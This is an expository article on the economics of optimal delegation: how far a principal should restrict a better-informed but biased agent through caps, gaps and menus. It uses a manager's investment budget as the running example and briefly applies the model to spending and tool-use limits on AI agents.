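# Optimal delegation: how far to restrict an agent whose preferences differ from yours

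## What is the delegation problem?

Delegation theory is the branch of economics that studies how much freedom to give someone who knows more than you do but wants something different. The principal hands over a decision and sets its limits, and the agent, who knows more, makes the decision. In the standard model, the principal cannot pay the agent for good choices or fine it for bad ones, and can only decide in advance which choices to permit. Bengt Holmström posed the problem in 1977.

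A firm's investment budget is the usual example. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that takes an established line of business into a new market. Headquarters has authority over investment, but a local manager sees market conditions at first hand and knows better how much to spend. The manager also likes running a large operation, and so prefers to spend more than headquarters would. *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* (Malenko, 2011) models this taste as a private benefit from every dollar invested. When the manager asks for a large sum, headquarters cannot tell whether the project deserves it or she simply likes big projects. Headquarters cannot easily do without her either, because most ideas start lower down. In a 1975 survey of Fortune 500 firms that Malenko cites, most respondents said that fewer than 20% of investment projects originated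 at the central office.

Suppose the best investment for headquarters is between nothing and $10 million, depending on local demand, and the manager always prefers to spend $2 million more than that. If headquarters lets her spend freely, the firm overspends by $2 million every time. If headquarters fixes the budget at $5 million, her preference for larger investments does no harm, but the firm makes no use of her knowledge of local demand. A spending limit of, say, $7 million is a compromise between these two options.

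An AI agent with a spending limit presents the same problem. A company might let an AI system buy its computing capacity. The system has information about prices and workloads that nobody at the company has looked at, and its training may have left it inclined to buy more than the company would want. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply the standard delegation model to AI agents almost unchanged. The highest permitted action in their version can represent a "spending, tool-use, or authorization limit". Saying that an AI system has preferences need not imply anything about its inner life. On one reading that Bergemann, Koh and Morris offer, it means that the system's choices are consistent enough for an observer to describe them as if the system were maximising something.

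### The model

The state, written θ, is the fact about the world that determines the best action. Here it is local demand, on a scale from 0 to 1. The action, written a, is the amount invested, on a matching scale where 1 stands for $10 million, so that the principal's ideal action is simply θ. The agent's ideal action is θ + b, where b is the bias: the gap between what the agent prefers and what the principal would prefer in the same state. For the manager, b is 0.2. He and colleagues use the payoffs that are customary in this literature:

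- principal: −(a − θ)²
- agent: −(a − θ − b)²

For each party, being twice as far from its own ideal is four times as bad. The principal's loss is the expected value of (a − θ)² over the possible states. Both parties want more investment when demand is higher. If they didn't agree on this, the agent's choices would be of no use to the principal.

The principal first chooses the delegation set, the set of actions it permits. The agent then observes the state and picks its favourite action from the set, the one closest to θ + b. Discretion is the agent's freedom to choose, measured by the size of the set. The agent has no discretion if the set contains only one action and full discretion if it contains every action. A cap permits every action up to some level and none above it.

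The table shows what the manager does under three delegation sets, with the squared distance from headquarters' ideal in brackets (on the 0-to-1 scale).

| Headquarters' ideal | Full discretion | Cap of $7 million | Fixed budget of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $6 million (0.04) | $6 million (0.04) | $5 million (0.01) |
| $6 million | $8 million (0.04) | $7 million (0.01) | $5 million (0.01) |
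| $10 million | $12 million (0.04) | $7 million (0.09) | $5 million (0.25) |

The cap makes no difference when demand is low. It helps when demand is moderate, because it holds back a manager who would overspend, and hurts when demand is high, because even headquarters would want to spend more than $7 million. He and colleagues trace the principal's loss to the same two sources. A delegation set can be so tight that it excludes actions both parties would prefer, or so loose that the agent can act on its bias. A principal who gives a biased agent more discretion uses more of its knowledge but contains less of its bias, and no delegation set can do both completely.

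The comparison depends on how often each state occurs. If all states are equally likely, the loss is 0.04 under full discretion, about 0.083 under the fixed budget and about 0.032 under the cap. Headquarters therefore benefits from using the manager's knowledge despite her bias, and benefits more if it caps her spending. If her bias were above roughly $2.9 million, fixing the budget would be better than giving her full discretion.

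All this assumes that the principal can commit, meaning that it sticks to the delegation set after the agent has chosen. But if the manager spends $6 million, headquarters, which knows her bias, can work out that the right figure was $4 million and will want to cut the project back. A manager who expects the cut will ask for more to begin with, headquarters will then discount her requests further, and soon the requests will carry little reliable information. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, cover both Holmström's case, in which the decision maker can bind itself to a rule, and the case Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed in 1982, in which it cannot. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, studied partial commitment and found that when the bias is small, the best arrangement is still a threshold below which the agent may do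 as it likes, for any smooth distribution of states.

### Why the principal cannot simply pay

*Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) treats it as a defining feature of the problem that the principal cannot use contingent transfers, meaning payments that depend on what the agent reports or does. If headquarters could charge the manager a fee t for each unit she invests, and she weighed the fee directly against her quadratic payoff, her preferred action would fall from θ + b to θ + b − t/2. With t set at 2b, she would choose exactly θ in every state, and headquarters would not need a limit.

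In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström recalls working as a corporate planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories, before he became an economist. He collected data for a large planning model meant to help top management decide where to invest. People at the factories wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded. He proposed that factories pay for their borrowing, at a price set partly by a market-like process. He describes the proposal as a failure, and now thinks that attempts to bring the market inside the firm are generally misguided.

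Measurement is a large part of the problem. Pay has to depend on something the firm can observe, so people work on whatever is observed. Holmström cites the bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers for selling extra products to existing customers. Some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The sham accounts earned the bank an estimated $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and its reputation suffered. Investment projects present further obstacles. Malenko mentions that their results may take many years to appear and that one division's project may affect another division's profits, so headquarters has no good figure on which to base the manager's pay.

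In a delegation model, the principal can see the agent's action but does not know whether it was right for the circumstances. Delegation models therefore differ from the incentive-pay models for which Holmström is better known, and which he helped to found with *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). In those, the agent chooses how hard to work, and the principal cannot see the effort e. It sees only the output x = e + ε, where ε is luck, and pays according to output. Neither party knows more than the other when they sign the contract. If pay rises linearly with output, the best share to give the agent is 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is the agent's risk aversion, σ² is the variance of luck, and c″ is the rate at which extra effort becomes more costly. The share is smaller when measurement is noisier, because strong incentives expose the agent to risk.

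Pay and restrictions can also substitute for each other. Holmström considers an employee who could work from home, where private activities compete with the job for her time. If she received the full value of her output, the employer could safely let her divide her own time. The smaller her share, the more time she gives to private activities, and the more of them the employer should exclude. On this account, a firm's bureaucratic rules are often a sensible response to the limits of pay as an incentive. The delegation model is the extreme case, in which pay plays no role and restriction is the only instrument.

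The assumption is less natural for AI systems. Bergemann and colleagues point out that raising an AI agent's reward need not cost anyone money. During training, a developer can attach rewards to any actions it can measure, and a ban is the extreme case, a reward of minus infinity. The delegation model fits better for someone who deploys a finished system, since that person mostly decides what to permit.

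Limits on an AI system's side effects can work as delegation sets or as transfers. An impact measure quantifies how much the system's actions change the world compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. A ceiling on measured impact works as a delegation set. An impact penalty, which reduces the system's reward in proportion to its measured impact, is a transfer with reward in place of money.

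### Why a rule is the same as a menu

A list of permitted investments lets headquarters make use of what the manager knows about local demand. Headquarters could instead ask the manager to report demand, and promise a particular investment for each possible report. But as long as that rule leaves nothing to chance, headquarters can do at least as well with a list.

1. Take any rule that assigns one action to each report, and collect all the actions that some report would produce. Call this collection D.
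2. The manager knows the rule, and her report affects nothing except the action. So she finds the action in D that she likes best in the current state and sends a report that produces it.
3. That is the action she would have picked if headquarters had simply offered her D as a menu. The rule and the menu lead to the same investment in every state.
4. The argument also runs in the other direction. Starting from any menu, headquarters can promise, for each report, the action that a manager in that state would pick from the menu. An honest report then gets her the best action available to her, and she has no reason to lie.

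For example, headquarters knows that the manager wants to spend $2 million more than the right amount, so it announces that it will ask her for the right amount and subtract $2 million from her answer. When the right amount is $4 million, she wants $6 million, so she reports $8 million and gets the $6 million she wanted. The subtraction constrains her only when she can't exaggerate enough to offset it. Because no report can exceed $10 million, she can never get more than $8 million, so the rule has the same effect as an $8 million cap.

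This equivalence makes the problem tractable because one can search through sets of actions instead of every conceivable procedure for consulting an agent. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) starts from this reduction. The equivalence also limits how the action can respond to the state. The action never falls as the state rises, and Amador and colleagues compare its possible paths to escalators and stairs. Over some ranges of states the agent gets its ideal action, which rises steadily with the state. Over others the action stays flat, and it may jump from one flat stretch to the next at a state where the agent is indifferent between the two. If headquarters permitted only $2 million and $8 million, for instance, the manager would switch from the lower amount to the higher when her own ideal passed $5 million, which is when headquarters' ideal passes $3 million.

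The result holds under two conditions. First, the rule must be deterministic, as Ball and Gao (2023) specify in *Benefiting from Bias*. A principal who draws the permitted set at random can sometimes achieve what no single menu can. Second, the principal must learn nothing beyond the agent's report. In Malenko's model, headquarters can audit a project at a cost, and a rule that depends on what the audit finds is not a menu.

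The second condition matters in practice for AI agents. Bergemann and colleagues count a tool call that an AI agent submits for approval as one kind of report. If the approver applies a fixed rule to the proposal alone, the approval step amounts to a list of permitted calls. It adds something beyond such a list only if the approver independently checks some of the facts.

### Origins and applications

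Holmström introduced the problem in his 1977 Stanford thesis, *On Incentives and Control in Organizations*, and took it further in a 1980 Northwestern University discussion paper, *On The Theory of Delegation*. According to Ball and Gao, his first main result is that the best delegation set is an interval when all states are equally likely, payoffs are quadratic and the bias is the same in every state. The agent may then choose any action between a floor and a ceiling.

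Melumad and Shibano kept the equally likely states and quadratic payoffs but let the bias change with the state. They showed that with enough disagreement, the best rule contains a jump. They also found that with enough disagreement, communication helps the decision maker but leaves the informed party worse off. They suggest this may explain why some parties avoid talking beforehand and why the law limits what regulators may ask.

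Economists have since applied the model to monopoly regulation, tariff caps and fiscal rules, among other things. A fiscal rule has much the same structure as the investment budget, because a government may know better than the people who set it how urgently it needs to spend, and may also like spending more than they do.

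## Why does a cap beat full discretion, and how tight should it be?

An $8 million cap does even better than the $7 million one for the manager in the investment example, whose bias is $2 million. When all states between 0 and 1 are equally likely and the agent's bias is b, the best cap is 1 − b, as long as b is below one half. Holmström's interval result implies that no other delegation set does better than this cap.

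### Deriving the best cap

Suppose headquarters slightly raises an existing cap. When demand is low, nothing changes, because the manager was already spending what she wanted. Her spending rises only in the states where the cap binds, meaning that she wanted to spend more than it allowed. Headquarters gains if its ideal investment, averaged over those states, is above the cap, and loses if the average is below it. The best cap therefore equals headquarters' average ideal investment over the states where the cap binds.

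The agent wants θ + b, so a cap of c binds when θ lies between c − b and 1. The average of θ over that range is (c − b + 1)/2, and setting this equal to c gives c = 1 − b. For the manager, an $8 million cap binds whenever the right investment is between $6 million and $10 million, and the average over that range is $8 million.

Ball and Gao give conditions under which the same rule holds for other distributions and for a bias that varies with the state. The resulting number depends on how common the high states are. If large investments were seldom right, so that the probability density fell in a straight line to zero at the top of the range, the rule would give a cap of 1 − 2b, or $6 million for the manager. (The expression 1 − 2b also appears for equally likely states in Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, but only because Jia measures the state by the agent's ideal action instead of the principal's.)

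Under full discretion the agent overshoots by b in every state, so the loss is b². The best cap changes nothing in the states where it does not bind. It binds over a stretch of length 2b, and there the error runs evenly from b too much to b too little. The average squared error on that stretch is b²/3 instead of b². The cap therefore saves (2/3)b² over a stretch of length 2b, which comes to (4/3)b³, and the loss under the best cap is

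b² − (4/3)b³.

In every state, headquarters does at least as well under this cap as under full discretion. When the right investment is $10 million, the manager spends $2 million too little with the cap and would spend $2 million too much without it. Under a tighter cap, such as $7 million, headquarters does worse in the highest states than it would with no cap.

A cap removes a fraction 4b/3 of the loss under full discretion, which is about 13% when the bias b is 0.1, 27% when it is 0.2 and 53% when it is 0.4. A cap therefore achieves little when the agent's preferences are already close to the principal's.

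### What a badly set cap costs

Bergemann and colleagues calculate the principal's payoff under any cap. For a cap c above b, the corresponding loss is b²c − (2/3)b³ + (1 − c)³/3. If the principal misses the best cap by a distance ε, the extra loss is:

- bε² + ε³/3 if the cap is too tight
- bε² − ε³/3 if the cap is too loose

(The first formula applies until the cap is so tight that it binds in every state, and the second until it is so loose that it never binds.)

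Small errors in setting the cap add little to headquarters' loss, because the added loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error. A cap of $7.5 million or $8.5 million raises the loss by less than 2%. The direction of the error matters more when the error is larger. A cap $3 million too tight, at $5 million, raises the loss from 0.029 to 0.056, while a cap $3 million too loose, at $11 million, raises it only to 0.038. However loose the cap, the loss never exceeds the 0.040 of full discretion, but tightening the cap can raise it to as much as 0.333, the loss if headquarters forbids all investment. A principal who is unsure of the right level, and equally likely to miss it in either direction, therefore has some reason to lean towards a looser cap.

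The formulas apply when the principal knows the bias b. A principal who is uncertain about b has to average over its possible values, which is a separate problem.

### Is the agent worth having?

Headquarters could also ignore what the manager knows and fix the budget at $5 million. Its loss would then equal the variance of the state, 1/12, or about 0.083.

A less drastic alternative is to keep the decision but ask for advice. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that if the decision maker cannot commit in advance to how it will respond, a biased adviser in effect divides the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true state. More precise reports are not credible because the decision maker knows the adviser would exaggerate slightly.

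With a bias of $2 million, the manager can credibly send only two distinct messages. She says "low" if the right investment is below $1 million and "high" otherwise, and headquarters responds with $0.5 million or $5.5 million. When the right investment is exactly $1 million, she would like to spend $3 million. Both responses are $2.5 million away from that, so she is indifferent between the messages. Above that point, she prefers to say "high". She says "high" nine times out of ten, so her advice tells headquarters very little.

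With N distinguishable messages, the loss from advice is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The maximum N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Crawford and Sobel also showed that, under further assumptions, both sides do best in the equilibrium with the most messages, so the comparison below uses that one.

| Bias | Fixed action, no agent | Advice only | Full discretion | Best cap |
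|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

Advice becomes useless once the bias reaches 0.25, because the adviser would then send the same message in every state. Full discretion is better than a fixed action until the bias reaches about 0.29, where b² equals 1/12. Between 0.29 and 0.5, the principal does better with a fixed action than with full discretion, and better still with a capped agent. At 0.5 the best cap has fallen to one half, the lowest action the agent would ever want, so the agent takes that action in every state. Above 0.5 no form of delegation is better than the principal deciding alone.

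Treating delegation as a yes-or-no question overlooks the middle range, where an agent is useful only with a cap. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) show in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that an AI system must be almost perfectly aligned before a person should be willing to hand it any decision whatever. For a particular kind of decision, better information can outweigh substantial misalignment, much as people use financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. The same is true in the standard example, where the option of a cap raises the largest tolerable bias from 0.29 to 0.5. Someone who tests an AI system only without limits and rejects it for doing worse than a fixed rule could therefore be discarding a useful system.

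Herrmann and colleagues also consider what they call reach. An AI system may have options its principal lacks, and so may face different decision problems than the principal would have. The standard example leaves this out, since its states are equally likely whoever decides.

All these thresholds express bias as a fraction of the range the principal considers possible. If the right investment could be anywhere from nothing to $20 million, the manager's $2 million bias would count as 0.1, and headquarters would lose little by trusting her. If headquarters already knew that the right figure was between $4 million and $6 million, the same bias would count as 1, and she would have nothing useful to contribute. Delegation is generally worth more when the principal is more uncertain, but there are exceptions. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) construct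 a three-state example in which spreading the states further apart, without changing their average, reduces the value of delegating.

### Why delegate instead of asking for advice?

In the table, full discretion does better than advice whenever advice carries any information. This is because, with two or more messages, the term b²(N² − 1)/3 in the formula is at least b², which is the entire loss under full discretion.

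Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, likewise concluded in a more general setting that a principal should hand control to a better-informed agent instead of consulting it, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher describe the choice as one between losing information by relying on an adviser with different objectives and losing control by delegating.

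The loss of information is surprisingly large even when the conflict is slight. Suppose the manager's bias were only $100,000, or 0.01 on the scale. With full discretion she would overspend by $100,000 each time, for a loss of 0.0001. If headquarters made the decision instead, her advice could convey at most seven distinct messages, and the loss would be about 0.0033, some 33 times as much. As the bias shrinks, the loss from advice falls roughly in proportion to it, while the loss from full discretion falls with its square.

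Commitment accounts for the whole difference between the advice column and the last column. Anesi and Seidmann point out that optimal delegation is equivalent to a version of the advice problem in which the principal commits in advance to a response for each message. At a bias of 0.2, commitment cuts the loss from 0.061 to 0.029.

Dessein considers two ways of handing over control while keeping some protection. One is to delegate to an intermediary, who can limit the loss of control while still hearing enough from the agent (Dessein 2000, an earlier working paper). The other is to keep a right of veto, which typically lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict is extreme. An agent that expects a veto has reason to propose what will pass, so its proposals follow the state less closely.

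Dessein's result compares full discretion with direct advice from an agent who knows the state exactly. It can reverse if the advice is indirect or the agent's knowledge is imperfect. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears a junior official's advice through a senior official who is biased in the opposite direction. The senior official filters the messages, which makes the junior official more willing to reveal information. For some degrees of conflict, the minister does better with this arrangement than by delegating.

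*Informational control and organizational design* reverses the result by letting the principal restrict how precise the expert's information is. In the standard example, suppose the manager could learn only whether the right investment was above or below $5 million, and headquarters invested $7.5 million if she reported "above" and $2.5 million if she reported "below". If she learned it was below, the right investment would average $2.5 million and she would want $4.5 million. That is closer to $2.5 million than to $7.5 million, so she would report honestly, as she would if she learned it was above. The loss would be about 0.021, compared with 0.029 for a fully informed manager under the best cap.

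Less knowledge can thus make a biased agent more useful, because it prevents the small exaggerations that full knowledge makes possible. Anesi and Seidmann find that this also holds under delegation. For every intermediate level of bias, the principal would prefer some less expert agent, who cannot tell certain states apart, to a full expert with the same bias. When the bias is small, the full expert is better. A principal can therefore sometimes limit what an agent can find out instead of what it may do, though controlling the agent's information may be harder than controlling its budget.

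### Formal and real authority

So far the agent has known the state without effort. Managers usually have to investigate, and how much they investigate depends on whether anyone will act on what they find. Aghion and Tirole (1997) build their theory of delegation on this point in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*.

Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision. A board of directors may have formal authority to reject an executive's plan, but if it knows much less than the executive, it will usually approve the plan because any alternative it chose might be worse. The executive then has real authority. A person who must approve hundreds of an AI agent's requests a day, with no time to look into them, is in much the same position as the board.

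In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal and the agent each spend effort to find out what the available projects are worth, and each succeeds with some probability. Whichever of them holds formal authority picks its own favourite project if it is informed, and accepts the other's proposal if only the other is informed. Given what each side knows, formal authority changes the outcome only when both are informed.

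Suppose the principal learns the facts with probability 0.3, and the agent's favourite project is worth 80% as much to the principal as the principal's own favourite. If the agent learns the facts with probability 0.5, the principal can expect 58% of the value of its best project by keeping authority and 55% by delegating (leaving aside the cost of its own research). But an agent who cannot be overruled has more to gain from investigating. If holding authority raises the agent's probability of learning the facts to 0.6, the principal can expect 60% by delegating, which is more than the 58% from keeping authority.

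The same reasoning weakens the case for delegation when the principal already knows a lot, because the agent's initiative is then worth less. Aghion and Tirole therefore predict that firms will keep control of decisions about their core activities. They also predict that firms will keep control of decisions on which a division's interests differ most from the firm's. Companies have traditionally kept advertising and union bargaining at the centre and left purchasing and manufacturing to the divisions. This fits the predictions, but Aghion and Tirole say that only more thorough studies could settle the matter.

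They also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the agent can start a project without approval and the principal can stop it later at a cost. If stopping is expensive, the principal will do it only when continuing would cause a large loss. The agent therefore keeps most of its incentive to investigate, while the principal is still partly protected against the worst choices.

The derivation of 1 − b takes the agent's knowledge as given. If the agent has to acquire that knowledge, a tighter cap makes learning about high states less valuable to the agent, so it may stop trying. This gives the principal another reason to hesitate before tightening the cap.

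### The ally principle

The ally principle is the claim that an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's should get more discretion. It holds in the standard example, where the best cap falls from 1 to one half as the bias rises from zero to one half, and the agent's range of choice shrinks to a single action. Anesi and Seidmann use the same name for a related claim, that a principal prefers to appoint a less biased agent. This also holds in the example, because the principal's loss under the best cap rises with the bias.

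According to *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022), Holmström showed that this principle holds under general conditions if the principal considers only intervals. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) confirms it in a different setting, where the principal sets a cutoff for acceptable projects. With two projects and normally distributed payoffs, the best cutoff falls as the correlation between the two parties' payoffs rises. The cutoff equals the value of an average project when the payoffs are uncorrelated, and it disappears as the correlation approaches one.

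But the principle was derived for particular models, and some reasonable changes to them break it. With finitely many equally likely states, Anesi and Seidmann find that a slightly more biased agent usually gets the same number of permitted actions, all shifted upwards a little. The principal removes the highest one only at certain critical levels of bias. As the number of states grows, the best set of permitted actions approaches the interval of the standard example, so this exception matters mainly when there are few states.

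Bargaining can reverse the principle that closer alignment leads to more discretion. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), a proposer who favours high actions offers a set of options to someone who can always insist on the status quo. When the proposer's best offer is an interval, it runs from a minimum action up to the proposer's ideal. The proposer includes the lower options only to avoid a veto. A proposer who expects the other side to want a high action as well can therefore raise the minimum with little risk, which leaves the other side less discretion.

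Ball and Gao show that when an agent bears the cost of acquiring information, a principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one for a range of those costs. To encourage research, the principal can exclude the action that an uninformed agent would most like to take. If the agent is unbiased, the principal would also want an uninformed agent to take that action, so excluding it hurts both. With a small bias, the two prefer different actions when the agent is uninformed, so the principal can penalise ignorance with less harm to itself.

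The ally principle may fail even in the standard delegation problem when the best delegation set is not an interval. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* cites this exception from Alonso and Matouschek's *Optimal delegation*.

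## When do restrictions other than a cap do better?

The $8 million cap is the best restriction to place on the manager because her bias is the same at every level of demand and every level is equally likely. If either assumption changes enough, headquarters may do better with a gap, which permits small and large investments but forbids some in between. A gap can also give the manager a reason to investigate demand.

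### When a single interval is best

Suppose headquarters keeps the $8 million cap and also forbids every amount between $5 million and $7 million. If the manager would have spent $5.5 million, she now spends $5 million, which is closer to what headquarters wants. If she would have spent $6.5 million, she now spends $7 million, which is further away. Because the loss grows with the square of the error, the harm slightly outweighs the benefit, and headquarters' loss rises from 0.0293 to 0.0300.

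Amador and Bagwell (2011), in *The Theory Of Optimal Delegation With An Application To Tariff Caps*, use a similar thought experiment. Removing a thin slice of actions makes the agent's choices less biased in the lower states and more biased in the higher ones, and also spreads the choices out. A gap is therefore more likely to help if the lower states are more common or the agent's bias is larger there.

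For quadratic payoffs, Alonso and Matouschek give an exact condition, based on a quantity called the backward bias:

T(θ) = F(θ) × (agent's ideal action in θ − principal's average ideal action over all states up to θ)

Here F(θ) is the probability that the state is θ or lower. The expression in brackets is how far the agent's preferred action in state θ exceeds the action the principal would choose if she knew only that the state was θ or lower.

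An interval is optimal only if T is convex (curves upwards) over the states in which the agent has a free choice. To see why, suppose the agent's ideal action rises at a steady rate with the state, and the principal forbids a band of actions of width w. At the middle of the band, the agent is indifferent between its two ends. Adding up the squared errors shows that the gap changes the loss by

2w × (average of T across the band − T at the middle of the band).

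The gap raises the loss where T is convex and reduces it where T is concave, because a convex curve is lower at the middle of a band than its average over the band, and a concave curve is higher. In the standard example, T is θ²/2 + bθ, which is convex, and a gap of width w adds w³/12 to the loss.

When the bias b is constant but some states are more likely than others, T is convex wherever f + bf′ is positive, where f is the probability density and f′ is its slope. Ball and Gao express this as a limit on the density's proportional rate of decline, which must stay below 1/b. For the manager, this means larger investments may become rarer by up to about 5% with each additional $100,000. The limit is looser when the bias is smaller, which fits Alonso and Matouschek's finding that intervals are optimal when preferences are sufficiently aligned.

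Convexity rules out gaps inside the manager's range of free choice, but headquarters might still gain by adding a separate option above the cap. Suppose the right investment is usually between nothing and $6 million, but on rare occasions is $10 million. With a cap alone, headquarters would set it close to $4 million. It can do better by also permitting exactly $12 million. The manager will not take this option in ordinary times, because she never wants more than $8 million then, and $4 million is at least as close to what she wants. When the right investment is $10 million, she takes the option and overspends by $2 million, instead of underspending by $6 million. Permitting exactly $10 million instead of $12 million would be worse, because she would choose it whenever the right investment was above $5 million.

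A cap is optimal only if the principal would not gain by also allowing an option above it. This requires that, in every state where the cap binds, the principal's average ideal over all higher states is no greater than the agent's ideal in that state. For a floor, the principal's average ideal over all lower states must be no less than the agent's ideal in each state where the floor binds.

*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2025) gives a sufficient condition that is easier to check than these. With a constant bias, some interval is optimal whenever the density is log-concave, meaning its logarithm is concave. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions qualify. The example with the rare $10 million investment does not, because its probability falls and then rises again.

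### Payoffs that are not quadratic

Quadratic payoffs treat overspending and underspending alike, which is often unrealistic. Amador and Bagwell allow much more general payoffs. Their version of the convexity condition is that

κF(θ) − w′(θ)f(θ)

must not fall as θ rises, over the states where the agent has a free choice. The term w′(θ) is what the principal would gain from a slightly higher action than the agent's ideal, and is negative if the agent overspends. The number κ compares how sharply the two parties' payoffs curve. It is larger when the principal has a stronger dislike of variation relative to the agent, and a gap is then less likely to help because it makes the actions more variable.

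Amador and Bagwell's conditions are necessary and sufficient for an interval to be optimal if the curvature of the principal's payoff is a constant multiple of the curvature of the agent's. For other payoffs the conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so an interval can still be optimal when they don't hold. Amador and Bagwell apply the result to trade agreements, in which a government knows best how much pressure it faces from domestic industries. In their simplest model, a maximum tariff is the best agreement if stronger pressure is at least as likely as weaker pressure, and in some cases where it is less likely. Governments under little pressure then set tariffs below the maximum, as members of the World Trade Organization sometimes do.

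*Generalized Delegation*, by Amador and colleagues, extends the method to sets made up of separate actions, intervals or a mixture. Its examples include hospitals that let volunteers choose only among fixed shifts and charities that suggest a short list of donation amounts. The theorem gives conditions under which no other set does better than a proposed one, but it doesn't show how to find that set, so the user still needs a good guess.

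*Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) shows that choosing which actions to permit is mathematically equivalent to choosing which states an agent with full discretion can tell apart, once the payoffs are suitably transformed. A gap in the permitted actions corresponds to a group of states the agent cannot distinguish. The paper uses known results about the information problem to find conditions under which permitting two separate intervals of actions is optimal. It also studies a regulator who does not know a monopolist's costs. With linear demand and a single-peaked distribution of costs, the best rule is a price cap, and the cap should be higher if the firm can choose to shut down.

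### An agent who responds too little

Some managers are too cautious, spending too much when demand is low and too little when it is high. Suppose the right investment is again equally likely to be anything from nothing to $10 million, but the manager's preferred investment ranges only from $3.75 million to $6.25 million. She agrees with headquarters when the right investment is $5 million, and for every $1 million it rises or falls from there, her preference moves by only $250,000 in the same direction.

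If she has full discretion, her caution causes headquarters a loss of 0.047. If headquarters permits only $2.5 million and $7.5 million, the loss falls to 0.021. Given a free choice, she would never go as low as $2.5 million or as high as $7.5 million. Restricted to these two amounts, she picks the lower one whenever her ideal is below $5 million, which is exactly when the right investment is below $5 million. She knows whether demand calls for more or less investment but adjusts too little, and the two options make her adjust more.

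If all states are equally likely, we can use the backward bias, T, to find when this becomes worthwhile. T is convex only if the agent's ideal action moves at least half as fast as the principal's when the state changes. Ball and Gao report that Melumad and Shibano showed that an interval is best when the bias is not very sensitive to the state, and that two permitted actions are best when it is sensitive enough. So a cap suits an agent that wants too much in every state, but helps little with one whose ideal action responds too little to the state.

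### Making the agent find out

A gap in the permitted actions can be useful even when the agent wants exactly what the principal wants. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, considers an agent for whom learning the state takes effort, and who would therefore investigate too little from the principal's point of view.

In his example, the right action is low with probability 3/8, middle with probability 1/4 and high with probability 3/8. Both parties lose 4 if the action is one step away from the right one, and 16 if it is two steps away. An agent who does not investigate chooses the middle action and expects to lose 3. Investigating removes that loss, so it is worth at most 3 to the agent.

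If the principal forbids the middle action, an uninformed agent has to guess between low and high and expects to lose 7. An informed agent loses only 1 on average, because the middle action is right only a quarter of the time. Investigating is now worth 6 to the agent. If it costs 3.5, for example, the ban leads the agent to investigate, and each party's expected loss from the decision falls from 3 to 1. Their combined loss, including the cost of investigating, falls from 6 to 5.5. If the cost is above 4, the ban makes the two worse off in total.

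Szalay compares this with courts that must convict or acquit, and with competition authorities that must say whether a merger would harm consumers. Neither can choose a compromise that would be sensible for someone who had not studied the case.

In his full model, the best gap is centred on the action an uninformed agent would choose, and all more extreme actions remain available. Its size depends on how much the agent cares about the decision. The gap helps most when the agent cares a moderate amount, because an agent who cares very little will hardly respond to it and one who cares a great deal will investigate anyway. In one numerical example with equally likely states, the gap covers about 4.5% of the range. It grows to about 17% if nearly all the probability is at the two ends.

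Ball and Gao combine costly investigation with a bias towards high actions. If the bias is small, the best set has both a cap and a gap around the uninformed agent's favourite action. For the manager in the standard example, that action is $7 million, the average right investment plus her $2 million bias. With a larger bias, the cap may already exclude the uninformed agent's favourite, and then no gap is needed. (Under the usual cap of 1 − b, this happens once the bias exceeds 0.25.)

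They also find cases in which the principal should add one isolated action that both parties consider too high in every state. The agent takes it only after learning that the state is very high, when the cap would be even further from the agent's ideal. The principal is worse off each time the agent uses this option, but the prospect of using it encourages the agent to investigate. Adding it can therefore benefit the principal overall when information is very hard to obtain.

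Both models depend heavily on commitment. If Szalay's agent investigates and finds that the middle action is right, both parties would like to lift the ban. An agent who expects the ban to be lifted has less reason to investigate. Szalay therefore limits his argument to settings where the principal cannot easily reconsider, such as the law, or would damage its reputation by doing so.

### Choosing among projects

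Many delegated decisions are choices among distinct projects rather than points on a scale. A manager may have to choose among a factory, a software system and an acquisition, and headquarters may not know which of them are available. Mark Armstrong and John Vickers modeled this problem in 2010. In their model, the principal can check the value of the project the agent selects and make permission depend on that value, but does not see the alternatives the agent passed over.

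Suppose an acquisition would be worth $2 million to headquarters and a factory $6 million, but the manager prefers acquisitions. If headquarters permits both, it gets $2 million whenever an acquisition is available, even if the factory was available too. If it bans acquisitions, it loses that $2 million whenever there is no factory to build. The ban is worthwhile if the factory is available more than a third of the time. Headquarters may therefore be right to forbid a profitable project if the manager would often propose it in place of a better one.

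In *Simple Delegated Choice*, Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2022) study a harder version in which the principal cannot check values even afterwards and can only permit or forbid each option. In their example, a firm is replacing a machine. The operator knows which machine would suit the work but does not pay for it, so each machine has some extra appeal to the operator, and the firm knows how much. A threshold rule, much like a budget, permits every machine whose extra appeal is below a set level.

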